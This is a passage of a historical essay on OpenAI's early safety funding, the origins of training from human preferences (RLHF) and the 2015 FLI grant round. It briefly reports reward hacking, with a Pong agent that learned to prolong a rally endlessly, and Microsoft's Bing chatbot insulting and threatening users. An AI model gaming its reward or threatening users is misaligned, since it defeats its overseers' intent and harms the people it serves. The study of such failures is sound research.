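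The safety plans of OpenAI's founders concerned who would control AI. In October 2015, Altman proposed a Safety Board, with Musk and himself as its first members, that would act as a "second key" before OpenAI released anything dangerous. In a November email that OpenAI has since published, he proposed a bylaw requiring the board of directors to approve the release of any technology that might threaten humanity. The articles of incorporation of 8 December say that the company may support efforts to develop AI safely, including "safety policy research". None of these plans called for a team to study how a machine could come to pursue the wrong goal.

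This also explains why safety and rivalry with Google are hard to separate in the founders' motives. For Musk, much of the danger was that a single company, DeepMind, would control the technology. He first proposed naming OpenAI "Freemind", as the opposite of what he saw as DeepMind's wish to rule everyone. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". That April he wrote that AI's power should be widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person, and that this was why he and his colleagues had created OpenAI. He had also called AI potentially the biggest near-term threat to human existence, so the rivalry was not only commercial. But someone could hold all these views without hiring alignment researchers.

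The published emails of 2015 don't mention the Puerto Rico conference. Musk had warned the press about AI in 2014, before the conference, and donated to FLI after it. It's plausible that the conference made him more willing to spend money on the problem, or other researchers more willing to join a laboratory with such a mission, but the founding emails don't support a stronger claim. They repeatedly mention Google, Facebook or DeepMind, mostly in connection with pay and recruitment.

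Ideas from Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's circles still reached OpenAI's founders. On 2 January 2016, someone whose name the court papers conceal warned Musk that giving AI away wouldn't solve the safety problem and might make it worse, and recommended a post by Scott Alexander. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied to Musk within the hour. He took the post to be about a "hard takeoff", in which a machine improves very suddenly, and said that OpenAI could share less of its science as it got closer to building such a system. Musk agreed in one word. So by the time OpenAI was a month old, its leaders knew the superintelligence argument well enough to discuss it, though their main answer was to spread power widely.

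### OpenAI's safety team and the $30 million

Technical safety research came to OpenAI with particular people. When *Concrete Problems* appeared in June 2016, Amodei still worked at Google Brain, and Christiano was a Berkeley student who had done part of his work on the paper at OpenAI. Both were OpenAI researchers by March 2017, when Open Philanthropy published its reasons for the $30 million grant. OpenAI therefore assembled the core of its safety team in the nine months before the grant became public.

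The order of events is even stronger evidence than these dates that OpenAI's interest in safety was independent of the grant. OpenAI first asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the larger grant, so somebody at OpenAI already wanted to do the research. The prospect of a grant may have encouraged OpenAI to hire Amodei and Christiano, both technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. But both men had worked on the problem for years and had published with OpenAI's Schulman, so OpenAI had ample reason to want them anyway.

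Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI, and didn't claim that its money would create a safety team. Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research wherever there was promising work to do, as well as for careful study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy judged that only OpenAI and DeepMind were trying to build transformative AI while also doing leading research and employing top researchers, so influence at one of them seemed more valuable to it than any single line of research.

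The grant also raised a conflict of interest, which Open Philanthropy disclosed. Karnofsky shared a house with Amodei and Christiano and was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. These ties make Open Philanthropy's favourable view of OpenAI less independent. They also make it more likely that Karnofsky could have influenced OpenAI's safety research without paying for a board seat.

Open Philanthropy's $30 million was a meaningful but not decisive share of the donations to OpenAI. OpenAI stated in 2024 that it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. If the true figures are close to those limits, donations totaled about $135 million, and Open Philanthropy gave about 22% of that and about a third of what came from donors other than Musk. Donors gave far less than the $1 billion pledged, a figure Musk had suggested because $100 million would sound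 hopeless beside Google's spending. The $135 million was about what DeepMind spent on staff in 2016.

The founders' emails allow a rough estimate of how much of OpenAI's yearly costs the grant would have covered. In February 2016, Brockman wrote that new researchers received a salary of $175,000 and a target bonus of $125,000. OpenAI had 55 staff in July 2017. At $300,000 each, they would have cost $16.5 million a year, and Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered about three-fifths of that. Sutskever also wanted to expand the computer cluster from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors, at a cost of up to $18 million over the following year. If OpenAI had spent the full $18 million, the grant would have covered a little under a third of its two largest costs, staff and computing.

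| Source | Money or discount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, as Altman requested | $20 million a year for three years | February 2016 |
| Microsoft, as first proposed | computing worth $60 million at list prices, for $10 million | September 2016 |
| Open Philanthropy | $10 million a year for three years | March 2017 |
| Musk, usual donation before he stopped | $5 million a quarter | up to mid-2017 |

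Tech Emails lists the request to Musk among the trial exhibits. On paper, at least, Microsoft's discount was worth more than Open Philanthropy's entire grant, and Microsoft had no particular interest in alignment. It wanted OpenAI to promote its cloud service, but Altman and Musk got it to drop that condition.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, suspected that the money didn't matter to OpenAI, which must therefore have wanted something else, probably the endorsement of a funder trusted by people worried about AI. The payroll figures count against his premise, since few organisations would consider three-fifths of their wages unimportant. He may still have been right about the endorsement. OpenAI's early talk of giving AI to everyone had alarmed some of those people, and Open Philanthropy had disagreed with it too. A public partnership signalled to them that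 OpenAI now took their arguments seriously.

An anonymous commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* described Altman's approach as more a friendly invitation than a plea for funds, saying he would have loved Open Philanthropy to join but wasn't worried if it declined. The commenter also rejected the idea that Open Philanthropy had brought OpenAI into existence, and said Karnofsky's work on the board was to make room for safety and governance concerns and encourage the other leaders to spend time on them. That kind of influence is almost impossible to measure, since nobody knows what the board would have discussed without him.

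The safety team also had little visible weight in OpenAI's plans. In July 2017, Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a list of what OpenAI needed to build "safe AGI": the best results in the field each year, many more processors, more staff and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. The list didn't include alignment research. In the same message, he predicted that OpenAI would completely solve the problem of adversarial examples by the end of August. The problem is still unsolved. His updates were for Musk, who cared most about beating DeepMind, so they may understate what the safety team was doing. In June, the team had published a paper with DeepMind on training machines from human preferences.

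### OpenAI without its donors

If the grants of 2015–17 had been the only thing missing, OpenAI would still have opened in December 2015 and hired Amodei and Christiano. The most likely loss is in governance, since a board without Karnofsky might have spent less time on safety. OpenAI would have missed the money more as 2017 went on. In August, Musk's family office withheld his usual quarterly $5 million, and Musk told it to keep doing so. In September, after a quarrel about who would control a new for-profit company, he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying.

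Open Philanthropy was by then one of OpenAI's few large donors, and it may have been ready to give more. Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, told him that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked" by the planned move to a for-profit and had potentially offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a charity. This account is third-hand, and Altman had his own reasons to mention a generous donor in a negotiation. If it's true, Open Philanthropy's money helped the case for remaining a non-profit in late 2017. Without it, OpenAI might have turned to investors sooner. A safety team could have survived that change, since OpenAI kept one after it created a for-profit arm in 2019.

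Without any donors, OpenAI itself might not have existed. Musk had promised to cover any part of the $1 billion that others didn't provide. Roytburg reports that Altman texted Musk in 2023 to say he didn't think OpenAI would have happened without him. Altman was probably flattering Musk to some extent, since he was writing to a powerful and angry former partner, but the emails support his claim. Musk helped write the announcement, offered to call hesitant recruits, approved higher pay when DeepMind made counteroffers, and asked Nvidia's chief executive for an early supercomputer.

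Most of the researchers had other job options. According to Brockman's notes on pay, DeepMind had offered Schulman $250,000 a year, Facebook had verbally offered another founding researcher about $1.25 million a year, and Goodfellow earned $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google. They could have worked on deep learning without OpenAI, which drew them from companies that paid better to a laboratory that talked openly about AGI.

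Altman might have found investors instead. He ran Y Combinator, he wanted a laboratory other than Google's, and his first email offered researchers the kind of pay they could get at a start-up. In 2017, Brockman and Sutskever seriously negotiated a for-profit version of OpenAI in which Musk would hold 51% of the equity. By then, donations had paid for a working laboratory and promising results, whereas in 2015 the founders had neither a product nor a plan for one. An investor-funded rival to DeepMind looks plausible by about 2018, and its safety team would have depended on whether the founders still cared about safety once shareholders were paying.

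Without Bostrom's and MIRI's ideas about AI risk, Altman and Musk might still have resented Google's lead and wanted a competitor, since their fear of one company's dominance didn't depend on Bostrom's book. But Amodei and Christiano, the two researchers at the core of OpenAI's actual safety team, would have had much less to work on, because both had developed their interest in contact with MIRI and its arguments. OpenAI could easily have set up a team to work on reliability without setting up one for alignment.

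### A team at Google or Microsoft

If donors had never founded OpenAI, a large technology company might have employed the same safety researchers. Google is the obvious candidate, because it owned DeepMind and already employed Amodei and two of his co-authors. Without OpenAI to leave for, Amodei might have stayed at Google. Google could also have afforded a safety team. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, which Hodson calls a pittance for its parent company, and a team of ten would have added very little to that loss.

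Microsoft had its own reasons to care about safety. In March 2016 it had to withdraw a chatbot within a day because users had taught it to post abuse, and Musk cited the incident as an example of how quickly AI could turn bad. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher who had convened the AAAI panel of 2008–09, became interim co-chair of the Partnership on AI with Suleyman in autumn 2016. DeepMind, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft founded the partnership to promote responsible work on AI. So some of the largest companies were willing to endorse safety publicly without a donor's money.

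Companies can endorse safety work without committing much to it, however. The Guardian observed in January 2017 that the partnership hadn't done much since its launch. Google Brain needed almost no resources to encourage *Concrete Problems*, whereas a standing team needs managers who will stop its staff from being moved to other projects. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called Musk's fears "hysterical" in 2016 and thought it far-fetched that AI could be a huge danger. Horvitz's panel had been sceptical too, so a Microsoft team under his influence would probably have worked on the reliability of products.

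A company team also has to publish for outsiders to build on its work. Some DeepMind researchers told Hodson that they needed layers of internal approval to submit a paper, partly because the company feared alarming the public about AGI. OpenAI, at least at first, recruited by promising openness. It also gave safety researchers a second employer, so DeepMind had more to lose by neglecting them. Years later, Karnofsky told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI was probably far more interested in the risks of advanced AI than whichever company would have taken its place. He had helped to fund OpenAI, so he was hardly neutral, but the attitudes at Facebook and Microsoft in 2016 suggest that he was right about the likely substitutes.

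The competition also left less time for safety research, because Musk's fear of DeepMind drove OpenAI to want more processors and faster results. With one fewer laboratory racing to build AGI, researchers would have had somewhat longer to work on safety. How much longer is unclear, because OpenAI's researchers would have been building similar systems at Google and Facebook. Without OpenAI, Google Brain would probably have produced a good deal of reliability research by 2017. Alignment research in industry would have depended mostly on DeepMind's group, and so to a large extent on whether Legg kept his job and his interest in the subject.

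## Would training from human preferences have been developed anyway?

In June 2017, OpenAI's safety team and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The paper showed that a machine could learn a complex task from people who only said which of two short clips of its behaviour they preferred. The method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a good test case because it later spread to commercial chatbots and its origins are well documented.

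### How the method works

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. For a robot that scrambles eggs, the reward would have to be calculated from sensor readings, and the robot might find a way to score well without making eggs anyone would want to eat. A person could demonstrate some tasks instead, but not to a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's. A person could also score everything the robot does, but it may need thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for anyone to watch.

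Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict a person's judgements and score the machine's behaviour in her place. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The machine acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase the predicted reward.
2. The software picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls them equal, or says she can't compare them.
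3. The reward model learns to fit all the judgements collected so far.

Let R₁ be the total reward that the model predicts over clip 1, and R₂ the total over clip 2. The model's probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula from 1952. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

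Suppose the model gives 2.0 to a clip of a robot attempting a backflip and 1.0 to a clip of it falling over. The predicted probability that a person picks the backflip is then 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice. This value is 0.31 if she picks the backflip and 1.31 if she picks the fall, so the surprising answer changes the model more. People make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random. This lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and stops the model from ever assigning a probability near zero to any choice.

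"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes training several reward models on different samples of the judgements and asking people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. It calls this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks the method worked worse than picking clips at random.

### What the experiments found

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human judgements performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm made most of the judgements, taking three to five seconds on each. However, the results from human judgements came from a single run per task, while the results they were compared with were averaged over five runs.

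Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, even with 5,500 judgements for each game. In the driving game *Enduro*, human feedback beat ordinary reinforcement learning, because the contractors favoured any progress towards passing another car, and a machine rarely passes one by chance. In *Q\*bert*, the machine never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, the method improved the machine's play a lot, but it couldn't match ordinary reinforcement learning even with simulated judgements based on the real score.

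People gave feedback on less than 1% of the machine's interactions with its environment, so the researchers could also teach behaviours for which no reward function existed. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips with 900 comparisons, in under an hour. It took 800 comparisons to teach another simulated robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a car in *Enduro* to keep level with the traffic.

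The experiments also produced a version of the reward hacking that *Concrete Problems* had described. When the researchers gathered all the judgements at the start of training instead of throughout, a machine playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept up the same rally indefinitely.

Very little of this work required a large budget. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 human judgements would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Salaries and failed attempts must have cost far more. Still, a university group could have afforded the experiments, so if nobody had done them by 2017, lack of money probably wasn't the reason.

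### Where the idea came from

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as two papers from a French group. In the earlier one, *APRIL* (2012), Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag wanted to train swarms of robots. An expert would find it very hard to write a reward function for one robot in a swarm, or to demonstrate what it should do, but she can often tell which of two attempts is better. *Programming by Feedback* (2014) proposed extending this idea to programming in general, with the user only comparing pairs of solutions. One part of the program estimates what she values, allowing for her limited competence, and another searches for the next solution to show her.

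These systems were much simpler than the 2017 system. The French group asked people to compare whole runs instead of clips. Its tasks were either small and discrete or had at most four degrees of freedom. The group also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features that a programmer had chosen.

The method of asking for judgements came mainly from Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, whose 2012 system learned from comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. In their experiments, a program stood in for the human. An older system, TAMER, by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, used real people, who scored a machine's actions so that it could learn a reward model. The RLHF Book lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* dates TAMER to 2008. TAMER's tasks were fairly quick for a machine to learn.

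Several other groups were also working on learning from human preferences. A 2014 poster for *Programming by Feedback*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, lists related work in robotics, graphics and information retrieval. Christian Wirth and Johannes Fürnkranz published a survey of preference-based reinforcement learning in 2013, two years before the FLI round.

The French research came from public institutions. Akrour and colleagues listed their affiliations as the University of Paris-Sud and the national research bodies Inria and CNRS. *Interactive Robot Education*, a 2013 set of slides by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, used Symbrion, a project that the European Commission funded from 2008 to 2013, to present swarm robotics. Wilson and his co-authors worked at Oregon State University, and Knox wrote his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin, both public universities. The funding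 of the American work is less certain, because a researcher's employer didn't necessarily pay for a particular project.

The grants of 2015–17 can't have paid for any of these papers, because the last of them appeared in 2014. Earlier safety donors probably didn't fund them either, since most of their money went to MIRI and FHI. The French work would very probably have been done in a no-ideas history as well, because its stated motive was the difficulty of programming robots and it needed no theory of superintelligence.

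### What was new in 2017

The main advance by Christiano and colleagues was scale. They used deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, and trained simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and Atari-playing agents without hand-chosen features. They gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as the French group, but this took less than ten times as much human time because the clips were short.

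Someone else would probably have taken this step soon. Christiano and colleagues placed their work in a recent trend of applying deep learning to older ways of teaching machines a goal. In 2016, other researchers had applied it to inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning. Learning from comparisons was an obvious next candidate.

But the opportunity was less obvious at the time. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human evaluations. He had an interest in remembering it this way, since it makes his own project look more original. Akrour's career gives some independent support, because he was one of the people best placed to scale up the French method and he moved on to other work. He says in a talk, *Programming Markovian Policies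 by Human Feedback* (Akrour, 2024), that he finished his doctorate on preference-based reinforcement learning in 2014 and then spent more than six years in Darmstadt, working on robotics and a different problem in reinforcement learning.

The aim was only partly new. Akrour and colleagues had already sought a way for users to convey what they wanted without writing it down. Christiano and colleagues connected the same problem to the gap between human values and the objectives of AI systems, citing Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems*. They also described their method as a special case of the cooperative game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proposed, one in which the human can act only by stating preferences.

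Christiano had first written about training from human preferences in 2015, and he expected simple versions to fail once people could no longer judge the consequences of a machine's actions. Remedies such as the AI-assisted oversight in his FLI project also depend on learning from judgements that take a lot of effort to obtain. He wanted to get the basic method working so that he and others could study the harder problem.

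### From simulated robots to chatbots

Christiano and his OpenAI colleague Alec Radford turned to language almost at once. In mid-2017 they built a prototype with the language models of the time, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that summer, started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first project in 2019. The RLHF Book's lecture lists the resulting paper, by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, as the first use of the method on language models.

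In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained on human preferences to follow instructions. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short commentary, called it the culmination of papers from 2017, 2019 and 2021. It added that InstructGPT should interest even people who care only about capabilities, because a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) performed as well as one with 175 billion. A smaller model is much cheaper to run, so any company selling access to language models now had a financial reason to use the method.

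In 2026, preference training is usually one of several stages in making a chatbot. Developers first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then use preferences to shape its tone, helpfulness and refusals, where a good answer is easier to recognise than to define. Some skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons. AI systems now make many of the judgements. Anthropic, for example, has a model choose between answers using a written list of principles. For mathematics and programming, developers often rely on software that checks whether an answer is correct.

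### Would others have got there?

In 2023, Christiano said that others would definitely have developed RLHF sooner or later. He said OpenAI's researchers had worked on it before it mattered much commercially, and that without them the work would have happened once it did matter. He acknowledged that companies might not have adopted it, and thought this most likely if cruder alternatives had worked just as well.

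Christiano's example was John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Christiano thought he would have developed RLHF, or something equally good, in any case. A reader who replied to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this unconvincing, because Schulman was motivated by safety. Schulman had co-written *Concrete Problems*, so the objection is fair if safety ideas are removed from the history. It is weaker if only the grants are removed, because Schulman had developed one of the algorithms that the 2017 paper used, and his interest in reinforcement learning didn't depend on a safety grant.

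The same reader pointed out that no other laboratory focused on capabilities set up its own RLHF programme between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The reader excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow from human preferences in 2022, but Irving had moved there from OpenAI by then, and Leike and Legg had co-written the 2017 paper. It is hard to find an early adopter with no connection to the original group.

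This doesn't show that nobody else could have invented the method, because after June 2017 anyone could read how it worked and rivals had no reason to discover it again. Companies' slow adoption of the method is more informative. The version for language models had been public since 2019, and if companies had badly needed it, more of them would have copied it before ChatGPT. This suggests that without the OpenAI and DeepMind researchers, commercial demand alone would not have produced RLHF for language models much before 2022.

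The participants also disagreed about how good the substitutes were. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good dialogue. Two OpenAI models from 2022 allow a rough comparison, because OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that human reviewers had rated highest and trained text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed real but modest differences. Another reader, who had tried text-davinci-002 as a conversation partner, found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. OpenAI may have used different data for the two models, so neither observation isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Text-davinci-002 shows that people could have used preferences in a simpler way, but it still relied on human ratings, so it doesn't show that they could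 have done without preferences.

Christiano's critic argued that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users in February 2023, showed how poor a product would be without RLHF. But the critic was guessing how Microsoft had trained it. Another participant in the discussion blamed poor data, noting that the chatbot repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, though neither of those had used RLHF. LaMDA is better evidence of what would have happened otherwise, because Google had ample money and its own reasons to want a polite chatbot. Its researchers had people rate LaMDA's answers and used the ratings to fine-tune the model and filter its replies, without reinforcement learning.

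One reply argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, as Christiano claimed, his work on it made no difference. The answer in the thread was that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that in most of science and engineering, bringing things forward is the main effect that anything has. On this view, his work made RLHF arrive sooner and perhaps in a different form, but RLHF would have been developed without it. The critic recalled researchers defending their work on RLHF in earlier conversations by saying that it plausibly wouldn't happen without them. Christiano replied that he had never thought that RLHF wouldn't happen. Publication dates are better evidence of whether it would have been developed anyway than either person's memory.

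### Timing, purpose and authorship

Without the grants of 2015–17, but with all else unchanged, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" would probably still have come out in 2017. DeepMind paid three of its six authors, and OpenAI had other donors whose money could pay the rest. The acknowledgements include thanks to both laboratories but mention no grant. Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI arrived only about three months before publication, and Christiano had developed the idea before FLI's grant recipients had spent much of their money.

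Without any safety donors, the delay would have been longer. The underlying methods were public, the experiments were cheap and other researchers were already applying deep learning to similar problems, so someone would probably have built a version for games and simulated robots by about 2020. The date for language models is harder to guess, because safety researchers also influenced how soon large language models appeared. Amodei and a colleague have recalled that his safety team did OpenAI's early work on scaling, partly to help people take safety seriously by forecasting AI trends. Without that team, both RLHF and the chatbots that needed it might have arrived later.

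Without donors, the authorship would have changed more than the date. OpenAI might not have existed, and Christiano and Amodei might never have worked on the project together. Christiano had considered using simulated feedback, as Wilson and his co-authors had. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that real human judgements would be more convincing. The most likely replacements were academics in robotics and reinforcement learning, or Legg and Leike at DeepMind. A paper by the academics would probably have cited the difficulty of programming robots and left out Bostrom.

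The researchers' purpose affected what they did next. A robotics group could have stopped once its robots behaved well, or a company once its chatbot was good enough to sell. Irving came to OpenAI intending to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Christiano's team began studying tasks whose results people need AI help to judge. If no one had feared that human judgement would eventually fail, this research would probably have started years later.

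Christiano admits, though, that the early start was worth less than he had hoped. Most of the follow-up ideas didn't work well even with models as large as GPT-3, and they seem to have started working only with later ones. He had expected the ideas to produce useful results with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. He considers this the best argument against the impact of his work, because safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent the intervening years on methods that worked with smaller models.

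## What did the 2015 Future of Life Institute grants change?

In April 2017, the funder Open Philanthropy reviewed the 37 projects in the FLI round and estimated which ones researchers would have pursued without the grants. The estimate is rough, and one of the people who made it had helped run the competition. The way FLI chose the winners also partly determined what the round could achieve.

### How FLI chose the winners

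FLI issued its call for proposals in January 2015, and Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, shared it with readers. Initial proposals were due on 1 March, so applicants had about six weeks at most. They had to submit only a short summary, a draft budget of up to 200 words and a CV.

According to the *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a good candidate for one of its grants would generally be a poor candidate for funding from NSF, DARPA or a company. Applicants had to aim at making AI more robust or beneficial, not more capable. FLI gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then, but it accepted work on near-term problems if the solutions looked like first steps toward solving longer-term ones. It didn't ask for earlier publications on the subject, because it hoped to draw researchers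 into areas that were new to them.

Tegmark (2015) announced in *AI grant results* that by the end of March, FLI's reviewers had invited roughly the strongest quarter of about 300 applicants to submit full proposals of up to 15 pages. Each applicant had to explain how the project fitted into their current research and list all their other funding, including any they had applied for. Outside experts reviewed the proposals in confidence, and a panel ranked them in late June. About half of the finalists, 37 of roughly 75, won grants.

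The large number of applications shows that many researchers were willing to write a page about safety for a chance at a grant, but not that they cared about safety. Open Philanthropy was surprised by how many proposals were strong. But GiveWell staff, who read the first-round proposals, found significantly fewer very strong ones than they had expected from FLI's poll of its reviewers.

FLI then pushed budgets down to fund more projects. It had advertised project grants of $100,000 to $500,000, but on its reviewers' advice it told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. The awards in its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) reflect this. The 32 research projects received $149,000 on average, and ten received less than $100,000, including three that received between $98,400 and $99,750. The largest award, $342,727, went to Russell's project on value alignment.

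Several applicants told GiveWell that they were thinking of withdrawing because the process demanded so much work for so little money. They stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. GiveWell suspected that the pressure to keep budgets low was partly to blame, and that it also helped to explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. Only one of the 37 winning projects mentions deep networks in its title, Fuxin Li's project at Georgia Tech on predicting when such a network will be wrong.

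Under the terms of Musk's gift, FLI also had to spend $2 million a year for three years, which made short projects hard to accommodate. Twenty-two one-year projects at $90,000 each would have used up the first year's money and left $4 million for later years with no projects to spend it on. Howie Lempel, who followed the round for Open Philanthropy, helped draw up the final budgets and stretched some projects over three years. Open Philanthropy's contribution made it easier to fund the short ones.

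Few winners could have created a new research post with this money alone. Many projects received about $60,000 a year for three years, which Open Philanthropy noted was less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. FLI also paid the longer awards as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for winners to plan hires and get university approval for them. For a professor with an established group, an FLI grant was mostly a supplement. It could change what a student worked on but would rarily bring in an extra student.

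### What difference did a second funder make?

Open Philanthropy supplied about a sixth of the money, and the effect of its contribution is a much narrower question than the effect of the whole round. In 2015, GiveWell staff thought the projects it added would very probably not have won grants in the competition without its money. By 2017, Open Philanthropy was less sure. About eight of the 37 funded projects had ranked below the cut-off when it decided to contribute, but FLI might have funded some of them anyway by trimming other awards. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

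Amodei's seat on the review panel gave Open Philanthropy a second kind of influence. He pressed for 11 proposals to advance to the second stage. Ten did, and Open Philanthropy's impression is that they wouldn't have without him. Four of the ten won grants, four were rejected, and the other two were either rejected or withdrawn. Open Philanthropy attributes the four grants largely to its own involvement and sees them as a sign that Amodei's presence was useful.

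That four-in-ten success rate is weak evidence for Amodei's judgement, since it is slightly worse than the rate for finalists in general. The budget was also nearly fixed, so a project he rescued probably took money from another one. He affected which research FLI funded more than how much it funded.

Open Philanthropy concluded that its money had probably added little to the round's wider benefits, because FLI would have gone ahead without it. Lempel thought the results justified the grant but was less confident that they justified the substantial time he had spent on it.

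### Which projects needed the round?

In its 2017 review, Open Philanthropy also judged the competition as a whole. It mostly avoided naming projects, so as not to damage anyone's reputation, but it gave numbers for several groups.

| Group | Projects | Would they have happened without the round? |
|---|---|---|
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 | No judgement given |
| Promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself | 9 | Unlikely |
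| Policy and strategy | 6 | Somewhat likely for at least some |
| People and organisations in effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely, in a similar form |
| Training: the Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme | 2 | No judgement given |

The groups add up to 29 projects, so at least eight are missing. More may be missing, because Open Philanthropy didn't rule out overlap between the groups. For example, Owen Cotton-Barratt's project at the Centre for Effective Altruism was about which kinds of safety research deserve priority, so it could belong to both the policy and strategy group and the effective altruism group.

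Taken at face value, the review indicates that nine of the 37 projects, or 24%, needed the round. If the four that looked best for the field and the eight unclassified ones needed it too, the total is 21, or 57%. The true share could lie outside this range, since "somewhat likely" allows that some of the other projects would have failed without it, but between a quarter and a little over half is a reasonable estimate. These projects may account for a smaller share of the money, because the largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom's policy centre, which fits the description of two groups that Open Philanthropy thought less dependent on the round.

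These figures apply to a scenario without the grants, in which the people in effective altruism would have had to turn to other donors who worried about AI. If there had been no such donors either, most of their projects would probably have disappeared too.

Dewey, who had helped run the competition, made the judgement about the four best projects, and FLI's staff read the review before publication. Both facts make a generous verdict more likely, so the admission that many projects might have happened anyway is more credible than the praise. Dewey had low confidence in his ratings because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth, and the three-year projects were only about half finished.

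### Papers, workshops and one meeting in New York

Open Philanthropy cited FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops to show how far the round had spread safety ideas. The workshop count covers every workshop that a grant winner organised or took part in, including any that they would have attended anyway. The grants themselves paid for 15 workshops and five academic courses, according to FLI's *2016 Annual Report* (2017).

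Forty-three papers in about 18 months is a little over one per project, which is respectable for such small grants. The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) lists another 33 for the following year. But these counts don't show what the same people would have published with other funding, and FLI counted generously. Its list for 2016 includes a technical report by Bostrom and a MIRI working paper alongside conference papers, and credits Bostrom's grant with *Safely Interruptible Agents*, although Orseau and Armstrong didn't acknowledge any money from FLI.

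In an interview at the end of 2016, a speaker for the Future of Life Institute said that the grants were small compared with total spending on AI research, but had made an enormous impact because AI safety research had been so short of funds and talent.

Open Philanthropy singled out one output, a workshop called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild". FLI co-organised and sponsored the workshop, which took place on 23 June 2016 in New York at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's leading meetings. That April, Steinhardt (2016, *CfP*) had posted a call for papers on how a system could cope with inputs unlike anything it had seen, how it could detect and adapt to large changes in its surroundings, and how people could monitor it and step in when something went wrong.

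All six of the workshop's organisers had links to the FLI grants. Steinhardt, Dietterich, Percy Liang of Stanford and Adrian Weller of Cambridge had each won one, and Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI, which had won two. Two MIRI researchers were therefore organising a workshop with a past president of AAAI, at a conference where MIRI's style of research had little standing. Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped to build the field, though Steinhardt was one of its advisers.

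The conference would have included this subject matter without FLI. ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016) lists a workshop on interpretability, organised by people from IBM and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and another on anomaly detection, organised by people from Berlin and Google. None of them had led an FLI project. "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" added a connection between such topics and the long run. Its organisers wanted systems to be "robust and beneficial", the phrase from FLI's open letter.

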